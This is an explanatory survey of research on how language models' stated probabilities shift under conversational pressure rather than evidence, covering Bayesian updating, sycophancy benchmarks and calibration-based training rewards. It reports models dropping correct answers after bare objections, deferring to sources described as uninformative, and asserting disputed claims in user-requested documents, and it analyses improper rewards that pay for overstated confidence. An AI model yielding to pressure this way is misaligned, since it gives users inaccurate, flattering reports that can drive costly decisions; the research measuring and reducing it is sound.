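# Making AI-stated probabilities respond to evidence and not to conversational pressure

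## Background: stated probabilities, honest reporting and how models are trained

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can state how likely a claim is to be true, either in digits ("80%") or in words ("very likely"). This is its stated probability, or its stated confidence when the claim is the model's own answer. Economists and statisticians have worked for decades on getting honest probabilities from people who might misreport them, and researchers now try some of the same methods on models. One reason is that a model's stated probability often changes during a conversation that adds no new evidence.

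Suppose an importer asks a chatbot how likely a shipment is to clear customs by Friday, and the model answers 80%. The importer, who has no inside knowledge, replies "I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, and the model lowers its answer to 55%. The reply was pressure, which means anything in a conversation, such as insistence or flattery, that pushes the model toward a view without being evidence for it. Evidence about a claim is anything more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse.

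The 25-point drop matters to anyone who uses the probability to make a decision. Suppose a backup order costs 3,000 euros, and a late shipment with no backup costs 10,000. At an 80% chance of on-time arrival, the expected loss without a backup is 2,000 euros, so the backup is not worth buying. At 55%, the expected loss is 4,500 euros, so it is. The importer then spends 3,000 euros on a backup because their own grumbling lowered the estimate.

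It is less clear how closely people follow such numbers. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt surer of their own decisions when the AI system advising them showed high certainty, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier studies with mixed results. In one, a model's accuracy affected trust, but its displayed confidence had little effect. But a user who does the importer's arithmetic, or a program that does it automatically, depends completely on the number.

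### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities can be a misleading measure of the model's confidence in a claim because, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explained in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, they express uncertainty about wording. A model may be certain that a treaty was signed in Paris and still divide its probability among "Paris", "In Paris" and "The French capital", so that each phrase gets a low probability. A stated probability expresses confidence in the claim itself, however the claim is phrased.

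The stated number is also text that the model generates. When a model writes "Confidence: 80%", it picks "80" from a probability distribution over all the numbers it could have written there. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training stated confidence, starts by extracting that distribution. Training can therefore change the number in the same ways it changes the model's other words.

The stated number does reflect information inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) copied the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B model from just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. That activity also explained a good deal of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

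Token probabilities are an unstable measure of confidence because they vary with context. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored the same fixed answers in different contexts, and the average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Measures of confidence can also move in opposite directions during a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four of them through the same transcripts of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed flat, while the likelihood of the answer's tokens often rose. The stated probability is the measure a user sees, and any model that produces text can supply it.

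### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if claims given probability *p* turn out true a fraction *p* of the time. If a model gives 80% to five claims and four come true, and gives 20% to five others and one comes true, those ten forecasts are perfectly calibrated, though in practice one would want hundreds before concluding that the model is. With that many forecasts, researchers can calculate the expected calibration error by sorting them into bins by stated probability, measuring the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that came true, and averaging the gaps.

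Models can do well on this measure. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, showed that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, and it stayed moderately calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic. In both studies, the models answered each question separately, and nobody disputed their answers.

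Suppose a user then doubts all ten forecasts without giving a reason. If the model lowers its five 80% forecasts to 55%, four of those five claims still come true, so the new forecasts are 25 points too low. A test that scored only the first answers would miss this. It would be worse if the model retreated to 50% on all ten claims, because its forecasts would no longer separate likely claims from unlikely ones. Five of the ten claims come true, so calibration would again be perfect, and even a calibration test run after the objection would find nothing wrong. The loss would show up in the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome coded as 1 or 0. The average score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.25.

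Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* that calibration research has mostly studied the first turn of a conversation. Their results show that good calibration on the first turn doesn't guarantee good calibration on the second. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, trivia questions and then sent a message meant to talk it out of its answer. The expected calibration error of a confidence score computed from token probabilities rose from 6 percentage points on the first turn to 26 on the second, and the error of the model's stated confidence rose from 22 to 42. For Gemma 2 9B, though, the error of stated confidence hardly changed on one of three datasets. All the models were small, so the figures may not carry over to today's largest systems.

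### Odds, log-odds and Bayes' rule

How far should a probability move when something new comes in? The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are $p/(1-p)$, so 80% is 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that: 1.39 for 80%, zero for 50%, and −1.39 for 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence *E*, then becomes addition:

$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \log\frac{P(E \mid \text{claim true})}{P(E \mid \text{claim false})}$$

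Suppose the importer forwards a notice of a strike at the port, and such notices are half as common before a timely clearance as before a late one. The fraction is 1/2, and its logarithm is −0.69. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to about 0.69, which is 2 to 1, or 67%. Evidence of the same strength that is independent of the notice would lower the probability further, to 50%. A second copy of the same notice should not change the probability, because it adds no new information.

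If the importer would object just as readily whether or not the shipment was going to clear, the objection has a fraction of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the model should stay at 80%. By going to 55%, it lowered its log-odds by 1.19, which would be the right response to news 3.3 times as likely to arrive if the shipment was going to be late as if it was going to be on time.

Log-odds also help to separate the strength of conversational pressure from the model's initial confidence. The shift of 1.19 that takes 80% down to 55% takes 99% only to 97%. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* to compare models at successive stages of training. Later versions changed their answers less often when the question included a wrong suggestion, mostly because they already held their answers more firmly. The suggestion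 moved their log-odds about as much as in earlier versions, or more.

### The elicitation problem

Economists face a version of this difficulty with people. A forecaster has a belief that nobody else can observe, and may have reasons to report a different number. Elicitation is the problem of designing a payment scheme that gets the forecaster to reveal that belief. A careless scheme can reward exaggeration. Suppose it pays one euro for every percentage point the forecaster placed on whatever happens. Someone who believes 80% earns 68 euros on average by saying so, and 80 euros by claiming to be certain. A scheme is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice, whatever they believe. The classic way to achieve this is to use proper scoring rules, which grade a probability against the outcome.

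A scheme that rewards honest reporting in theory can still fail with real participants. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a widely used scheme in which the participant's report determines the chance of winning $8. With a true probability of 0.8, an honest report wins 84% of the time, a report of 0.7 wins 83% and a report of 0.6 wins 80%. The experimenters told participants the true probability, so any other report was a misreport. Participants who also saw the incentives in numbers misreported more often than those who did not, and their errors tended toward the middle of the scale. Incentive compatibility therefore depends on an assumption about participants, in this case that they maximize their overall chance of winning and can calculate it.

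For a language model, the training reward takes the place of the payment. Training makes outputs with high rewards more likely, and incentive compatibility means that the honest number gets the highest reward on average. "Honest" is harder to define for a model than for a person, because Tran's measures diverge, which leaves it uncertain whether the model has a single belief for the number to match.

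### Training methods in outline

A model first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. The result is called a base model. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant.

The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts and the responses they want, then train the model to reproduce those responses. Lin and colleagues used this method to teach GPT-3 to state its confidence. They labelled each answer with the model's actual success rate on that type of problem.

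In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, the score is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. In their experiments, a model trained this way on one question set became worse calibrated on others, with its expected calibration error rising from 0.40 to 0.46.

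When no rule can score the responses, developers rely on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers the first. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses with high predicted rewards, with a penalty for diverging too far from the model it started as.

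RLHF is also often blamed for sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user believes or wants. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a slight preference for agreement can grow. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where *r* is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose every response that endorses a user's false claim gets *d* more reward than every response that corrects it. The log-odds of endorsing the claim then rise by β*d*. If β*d* is 1.39, a model that endorsed the claim 20% of the time before training will endorse it 50% of the time afterward.

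Researchers disagree about whether human raters have that taste. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined when this happens in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, grading three large sets of human comparisons. In one, the preferred response was the more agreeable of the two 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In another, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, in which case agreeing is not a fault.

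Preference optimization uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the model directly on the preference data, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The pairs don't have to come from human raters, and a developer can write them to teach a particular habit. DPO's effect on sycophancy varies between models. In the models that Yao and colleagues examined, the habit of dropping a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason was already present after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then strengthened the habit in one family of models and weakened it in another, so human approval explains at most part of it.

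Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, and training scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get values of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training favours the first two. If all four earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group contributes almost nothing to learning, however many of its answers were wrong.

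### Resistance and responsiveness

Any of these methods could train the model in the customs example to stay at 80%, but the model should keep that figure after the grumble and change it after the strike notice. Resistance is how often a model keeps its report when the user applies only pressure. Responsiveness is how often it revises its report correctly when it receives evidence. A method has to produce both. A model that never revises its report is resistant but not responsive, and one that always gives way appears responsive whenever the user happens to be right.

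Training a model only to resist pushback can make it worse at correcting its errors when it sees evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used DPO to teach Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers when a user pushed back. On a fact-checking dataset, the model gave way 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers 54 points less often when given the passage that settled the question. Training on examples of both resisting pushback and correcting errors helped, but for each of the four models tested, the two abilities still did not improve together on at least one of the four datasets.

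Models can also overcorrect when told to resist pressure. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varied evidence and pressure separately around the same claim and tested instructions meant to make models ignore the pressure. In some settings, the models moved away from the conclusion the user was pressing for, which is still a response to pressure. But reducing pressure-following does not seem to require making models less responsive to evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a technique that, without retraining, changes how much attention a model pays to different parts of the conversation. Averaged over five models, it cut pressure-following by 18.8 points compared with the strongest alternative, and it raised correct updating by 5.5 points in conversations where a user's false claim and contrary evidence arrived together.

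## Telling evidence from pressure, and measuring the difference

When someone disagrees with a model, Bayes' rule determines how far its number should move, once it is known how often that person is right. Suppose a model gives a claim 80%, and a source then says the claim is false. The source's reliability, *r*, is the probability that what it says about such questions is correct. If the claim is true, the source calls it false with probability 1 − *r*, and if the claim is false, with probability *r*. The model's odds were 4 to 1, so:

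$$\text{new odds} = 4 \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

A source with *r* = 0.5 is no more informative than a coin toss, so the model should stay at 80%. At *r* = 0.7 the odds fall to 12 to 7, or 63%, and at *r* = 0.9 they fall to 4 to 9, or 31%. At *r* = 0.8 the model should be at 50%, so it should consider the claim more likely false than true only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's initial 80% confidence. A source that is usually wrong should raise the model's probability, to 90% if *r* is 0.3.

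By the same formula, the chatbot's drop from 80% to 55% would have been correct if the importer's unexplained objections were right about 77% of the time.

If the source with *r* = 0.7 repeats its statement word for word, the model should stay at 63%, because someone who has already said the claim is false is equally likely to repeat that whether or not the claim is true. A model that treats the repetition as independent evidence multiplies its odds by 3/7 again and falls to 42%, so it now considers the claim more likely false than true. If the source makes the statement five times in all, the same mistake lowers the probability to about 5%. When two people have read the same news article, their errors are partly shared, so the second person's statement should move the model, but less than an independent statement would.

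The formula assumes that the source always gives a verdict, but users mostly speak up when they dislike an answer. The update should therefore depend on how much more often they dispute wrong answers than right ones. If a user disputes 90% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones, an objection multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 60/90, and the model should lower its probability from 80% to 73%. If a user disputes every answer, an objection provides no information, even if the user is an expert.

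### Why ordinary conversations mix the two

A user who writes "I don't think that's right" is putting pressure on the model but may also know something the model doesn't. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) gives this as the reason sycophancy is hard to measure in natural conversations. The objection deserves more weight from a customs officer at the port than from an impatient buyer, but the transcript often doesn't show who wrote it.

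Checking the final answers against the truth only partly solves this. A source with *r* = 0.9 is wrong one time in ten, and when it is wrong, a model that moves from 80% to 31% ends up further from the truth even though it updated correctly on the information it had.

A model can also make two different mistakes about a source. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with distinguishing a wrong estimate of a source's reliability from a failure to use a correct one. A model makes the first mistake if it misidentifies the importer as a customs expert, and the second if it identifies the importer's claim as a guess but still changes its probability. Experiments that state the source's reliability in the prompt mainly test for the second mistake.

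A before-and-after comparison needs a control. When Tran had the user reply "I think that's wrong", Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 0.16 on average. But it also fell by 0.10 when the user said the answer was correct and asked for it again, so more than half of the objection's apparent effect may have come from the extra turn. Only that model showed this effect, and Phi-4's confidence rose after the same kinds of message.

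The timing of the "before" number also matters, because a model asked for its original confidence after reading the user's reply may give a number that the reply has already influenced. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes down its claims and its confidence in them before it reads the reply.

### Changing whose opinion it is

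Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate information from pressure by varying whose opinion the prompt included. They gave models a situation and a piece of evidence, then asked for the probability of some outcome. One version of the prompt contained no opinion. In another, a person with a common first name believed that the outcome would happen, and in a third the user believed it. The model has no more information about the user than about the named person. If it treats the opinion purely as information, its probability should shift by about the same amount in both cases, so any extra shift for the user counts as sycophancy.

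The tasks were predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether a culture would accept it. Adding the user's opinion to the prompt moved the probabilities from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 toward that opinion by 0.15 in log-odds. The shift was 0.40 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model. Those shifts would raise a probability of 50% to 54%, 60% and 76%.

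GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.32 when the opinion came from a stranger and by only 0.08 more when it came from the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 0.08 for the stranger and a further 0.07 for the user. Without the stranger comparison, GPT-4o-mini would have seemed more than twice as sycophantic as Claude Haiku 4.5, when the two differed mainly in how much weight they gave to anybody's opinion. Nearly all of Llama's shift was specific to the user. The sizes of these shifts depend on the method. When Atwell and colleagues asked Llama each question five times with some randomness, its total shift was 0.51.

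Attributing the opinion to a stranger is an imperfect control. As Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, a user who mentions only one person's opinion may be hinting that they share it, in which case the control already includes some of the pressure. In real conversations, the user may also know more than a stranger would, for instance about their own plans.

BASIL's second measure compares the probability a model gives after seeing the evidence with the probability it should give, calculated from three of its other estimates. These are how likely the outcome is before the evidence, how likely the evidence would be if the outcome happened, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did not happen.

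Suppose a model initially gives an outcome a 60% probability, and puts the chance of seeing certain evidence at 70% if the outcome happens and 35% if it doesn't. Seeing the evidence should double its odds, raising its probability to 75%. If it reports 80%, then 85% after the user says they favour the outcome, its error grows from 5 points to 10. If it instead reports 65% after seeing the evidence, and the user's opinion raises that to 70%, its error falls from 10 points to 5. That improvement is luck, because the opinion would have pushed the estimate up wherever it started.

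This measure doesn't require an outside answer, so it works for moral questions as well as forecasts. When models had overreacted to the evidence and then moved toward the user's opinion, the typical error rose by 0.03 to 0.21, but when they had underreacted, it fell by 0.09 to 0.36. The arithmetic almost guarantees this pattern, because raising a number that is already too high increases its error. Across all cases, the two effects largely cancelled, leaving changes between −0.03 and +0.06.

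Those changes are small compared with the models' baseline errors. With no opinion in the prompt, the models' reports already missed their own implied probabilities by a typical 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.45 for Mistral 7B. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) likewise found that two models reported lower probabilities than their own stated numbers implied. BASIL also uses the same target with and without the user's opinion, which assumes that the opinion contains no information. If a well-informed user gave an opinion and the model adjusted its probability by the right amount, BASIL could record the adjustment as an error.

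### Fixing the right answer in advance

Yang and Yeung avoid this problem with their Bayesian-witness benchmark, where the correct probability is known. Each episode has a hidden fact with two possible values, equally likely at the start. The model receives signals of stated strength, so the experimenters can compute the correct probability exactly by adding log-odds. After the model commits to an answer and a confidence, they change the prompt in one of several ways and see how this affects its report.

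One test presents the same user disagreement in two versions of an episode but changes the user's stated reliability. The correct probability moves when the user is reliable, because the disagreement is evidence, but not when the user is right half the time, because the disagreement then provides no evidence. Yang and Yeung ran this test on the 7-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with 600 episodes.

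| Change to the prompt | Answers flipped, 7B | Average change in confidence, 7B | Answers flipped, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Prestige | 0% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Bare pressure | 77% | 0.14 | 91% |
| Evidence now favours the other answer | 98% | 0.17 | 92% |
| Reliable expert disagrees | 60% | 0.08 | 92% |
| Source with *r* = 0.5 disagrees | 54% | 0.14 | 92% |

Irrelevant features of a prompt have little effect on either model. Changes of style and prestige flipped none of their answers. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports something similar for estimates computed from models' word probabilities. An irrelevant administrative sentence barely moved these estimates, while contradictory evidence moved them in the right direction in at least 96% of repeats. After the evidence was reversed, the confidence of both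 Qwen models was within about 0.03 of the correct probability, so their trouble is not a general inability to update.

The models handle testimony badly. The 3B model flipped equally often for an expert and for an uninformative source (*r* = 0.5), for which it should never have flipped. The 7B model did only slightly better, flipping 60% of the time for the expert and 54% for the uninformative source, and its confidence moved further for the uninformative source. It isn't clear from these figures how often the expert should have prevailed, because strong earlier signals can outweigh one good witness.

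The episodes are artificial, and real users don't come with a stated reliability. Yang and Yeung therefore also had three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, then pressed them insistently. Each model received 300 questions, and the models gave in on 58% to 90% of them. All the models were small and open because the benchmark was mainly meant to test a way of blocking pressure inside a model's activations.

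The two reliability levels in the table show whether a model discriminates at all. To see whether it moves by the right amount, one needs a whole range of them. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, supplied that for two other small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. Their questions had four options, and the prompt contained a hint that a source favoured one of them. If the source names the right option with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, the hint should change the log-odds of the named option by

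$$\log\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The shift is zero at *r* = 25%, which is chance with four options, and negative below that. Guo and colleagues did not ask the models to state probabilities, but estimated each one from how often an option was the final answer over hundreds of runs.

Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the shift by 5.89. It increased by 1.46 in Qwen and by only 0.40 in Gemma. Both models still moved toward the named option when the prompt described the source as 25% accurate, and even when it described the source as never right. They could move away from an option when a professor said "the answer is not (X)", but they did not when a source described as always wrong chose (X), which implies the same thing.

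The title refers to hints of the form "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". In both models, these hints raised the log-odds of the named option by about 2 or more on average, enough to raise its probability from 25% to 71%. A friend's hint had nearly the same effect, and a professor's had a somewhat larger one. The effect varied a good deal between questions, and the dog's and friend's hints usually had large effects on the same questions. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds, but only by about 0.44.

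Training could produce this pattern. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues taught a tiny model that one source was informative and another was useless, then rewarded it for following hints from either. Afterward, the model moved substantially toward the useless source's hints, though less than toward the informative one's. The researchers could not check whether the same thing had happened to Qwen and Gemma because they had no access to versions saved during training.

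### What is known about larger models

Most measurements on larger commercial models count changed answers. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a confident false claim from a supposed expert. With the claim, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time, and the later GPT-5 did so 4% of the time. Even the 4% overstates how often the claim changed GPT-5's answer, because in 35 of the 47 cases it had chosen the same wrong answer without the claim.

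Çelebi and colleagues also measured confidence where they could, using the probabilities of the answer tokens. GPT-4's probability for the correct option fell by 0.51 on average, and its probability for the expert's option rose by 0.69. For GPT-4.1 the changes were 0.01 and 0.02. Their main results don't include these figures for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the experts in PARROT are always wrong, a model that ignored experts altogether would get a perfect score. But a real physician's confident opinion on a medical question is evidence that a good model should give some weight.

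Resistance to one kind of pressure may also be a poor predictor of resistance to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up with the expert's answer on only 11% of the questions in PARROT. But in *Certainty robustness* (2026), where the user simply replied "You are wrong!", it abandoned 93 of its 131 correct answers and corrected 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 of 133, and Gemini 3 Pro 14 of 169. The two tests used different questions, which could explain some of the contrast.

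In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) compare a model's responses to opposite nudges on the same question, such as "I'm certain" that a claim holds and "I'm certain" that it doesn't. To get the score, they divide how often the model agrees with the claim when nudged toward it by how often it agrees when nudged away, then take the base-10 logarithm. A model that agrees 60% of the time when nudged toward the claim and 30% when nudged away scores log 2, or 0.30. They can compute the score without knowing the correct answer. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 500 prompts from each of three datasets.

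On moral disputes from Reddit, the average score was 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, equivalent to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" generally had the strongest effect. On contested yes/no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero because it tended to move away from the user's view. Very high scores can come from the formula, which adds one millionth to each rate to avoid dividing by zero. Mistral reached 5.97 in one condition, a ratio of nearly a million, which is too large to measure with 500 prompts. Each answer in SWAY is a single word, so the score would miss a drop in confidence from 95% to 55% if the model's answer stayed the same.

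In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure such partial movement in the flagship models of August 2026. They generated 32 prompts about each of 349 factual propositions, written as if by users who ranged from sceptical to convinced, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. Two other language models read each prompt and each response, and estimated what its writer would consider a fair price for a bet that the proposition was true. The Pander Score is 100 times the slope of the response's log-odds against the user's, averaged over propositions. It is 0 if the responses don't depend on the user's view, and 100 if they move as far as the user's view does.

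In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28. A score of 28 means that if the model would otherwise put a proposition at 50%, its response would convey about 40% to a user who put it at 20% and about 60% to a user who put it at 80%.

Scores rose for all 18 models when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a report based on it. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim seemed to matter. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 1 to 19 and GLM-5.2's from 28 to 70. A model that would dispute a claim in conversation may still write it into a document.

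The rankings change little when the judges change, but the sizes of the scores are less certain. Every model tested had a conversational score 8 to 22 points higher when one of the two prompt-writing models wrote the prompts than when the other did, a difference as large as most of the gaps between flagship models. The score also measures only resistance, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge.

There are still few measurements of a frontier model's own stated probability before and after bare pressure. The two commercial models in BASIL are small, and the *Pander Score* uses other models to infer probabilities from prose. A model could write equally cautious paragraphs to two users and still give them different numbers if they asked for a percentage. The best models' low conversational scores are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that the probabilities these models state when asked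 would be equally stable.

### Could giving way be reasonable doubt?

Some of this behaviour is defensible. People who object often have a reason, even if they don't state it. Models can be overconfident, and an objection may prompt a useful reassessment. BASIL includes cases in which the user's opinion moved a model closer to the probability it should have reported.

The first part of the defence fails when the prompt rules out hidden knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B switched 54% of its answers to match a source that the prompt described as right half the time, and the models in Guo and colleagues' experiment moved toward sources that were never right. A model that discounts the prompt's description of a source should also discount the hint, which comes from the same prompt.

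In the available tests, a second look made models' answers worse, when a useful one would have improved them. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly before the user replied "I think that's wrong". After that reply, it lost 71 of the correct answers and fixed 12 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. All three frontier models in *Certainty robustness* also lost more correct answers than they gained, though the difference was small for Gemini 3 Pro.

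Overconfidence doesn't explain the retreat in Tran's case either. In a version where the user disputed the answer and offered a wrong alternative, the model's average stated confidence fell from 28% to 10%, while the share of its answers that were correct fell from 59% to 44%. The model was therefore underconfident by 31 percentage points before the user objected and by 34 points afterward.

A model that becomes less sure of itself should move toward 50% whichever side the user takes, while a model that defers should move toward the user's side. In the *Pander Score*, most models responded more favourably to a claim when the user believed it and less favourably when the user doubted it. The questions were chosen so that the user was unlikely to know anything the model didn't.

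Still, the defence is right that zero movement is too strict a standard for real users, whose objections probably carry some information. To measure how much, researchers could collect claims that a model rated at 80% and that users disputed without giving a reason, then check how many were true. If 73% were true, the model should drop to 73% when a user objects, and dropping to 55% would be a mistake. The figure will depend on who is objecting and to what. The model should move much further when a patient denies having taken a drug than when the same patient disputes the drug's chemical formula.

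## Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers usually know only whether an answer turned out to be correct, so they can't train a model to repeat the right probability. They can instead reward it with a proper scoring rule, which is calculated from the model's stated probability and the outcome. On average, stating the true probability earns the best score.

### The Brier and logarithmic rules

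Suppose a claim is true with probability *p* and the model states *c*. Its Brier score is (1 − *c*)² if the claim is true and *c*² if it is false, and lower scores are better. The proof that honesty is best takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{expected score} &= p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 \\
\text{slope as } c \text{ changes} &= -2p(1-c) + 2(1-p)c = 2(c-p) \\
\text{slope} &= 0 \text{ only at } c = p
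\end{aligned}$$

The slope is negative below *p* and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest at *c* = *p*. Multiplying out the first line gives *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on what the model reports, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. If a model's belief is 80% and it reports 55%, its expected score rises from 0.16 to 0.22. Misreporting by five points adds only 0.0025, so the incentive against small misreports is very weak.

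The logarithmic rule gives the model ln *c* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *c*) if it is false, and higher scores are better. The slope of the expected score is *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*), which is also zero only at *c* = *p*. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors. If the model gives 80% to a false claim, the penalty is 0.64 under the Brier rule and 1.61 under the logarithmic rule. At 99%, the penalties are 0.98 and 4.61. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as *c* approaches 1.

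*SEVA* (2026), a system that checks whether sources support a claim, uses a calibration reward that looks sensible but is improper. It adds 0.15 times the model's stated confidence if the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times that confidence if the verdict is wrong. If the model states confidence *c* and has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *c*(0.25*p* − 0.10). The model therefore maximizes this reward by stating full confidence when *p* is above 40% and zero confidence when *p* is below 40%. The scheme that paid one euro per percentage point had the same flaw.

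A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the reward depends only on the stated probability and the outcome. The guarantee no longer holds when developers also reward approval or when the forecast changes what happens.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The best-known use of a proper rule in training is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the method that Damani and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the usual right-or-wrong reward. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain that answer is, and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. A program then compares the answer with the known correct one. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², and a wrong one earns −*c*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right,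 the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

An honest report makes the last term zero, so the expected reward is *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. With honest reports, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.09. If the model gives the first answer but claims 95% confidence, its average reward falls to 0.24.

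Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs from each question, leaving the model eight paragraphs to read. They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with a second full-sized model trained to predict whether the first one was right. They also tested all of these on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science.

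| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated calibration error. The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error of 0.37 and got 37% of the questions wrong, as it would if it claimed near-certainty every time. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. With RLCR, a randomly chosen right answer had a 69% chance of getting a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

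On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, which is less than half that of ordinary training but still large. Results were similar after training on mathematics, with an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

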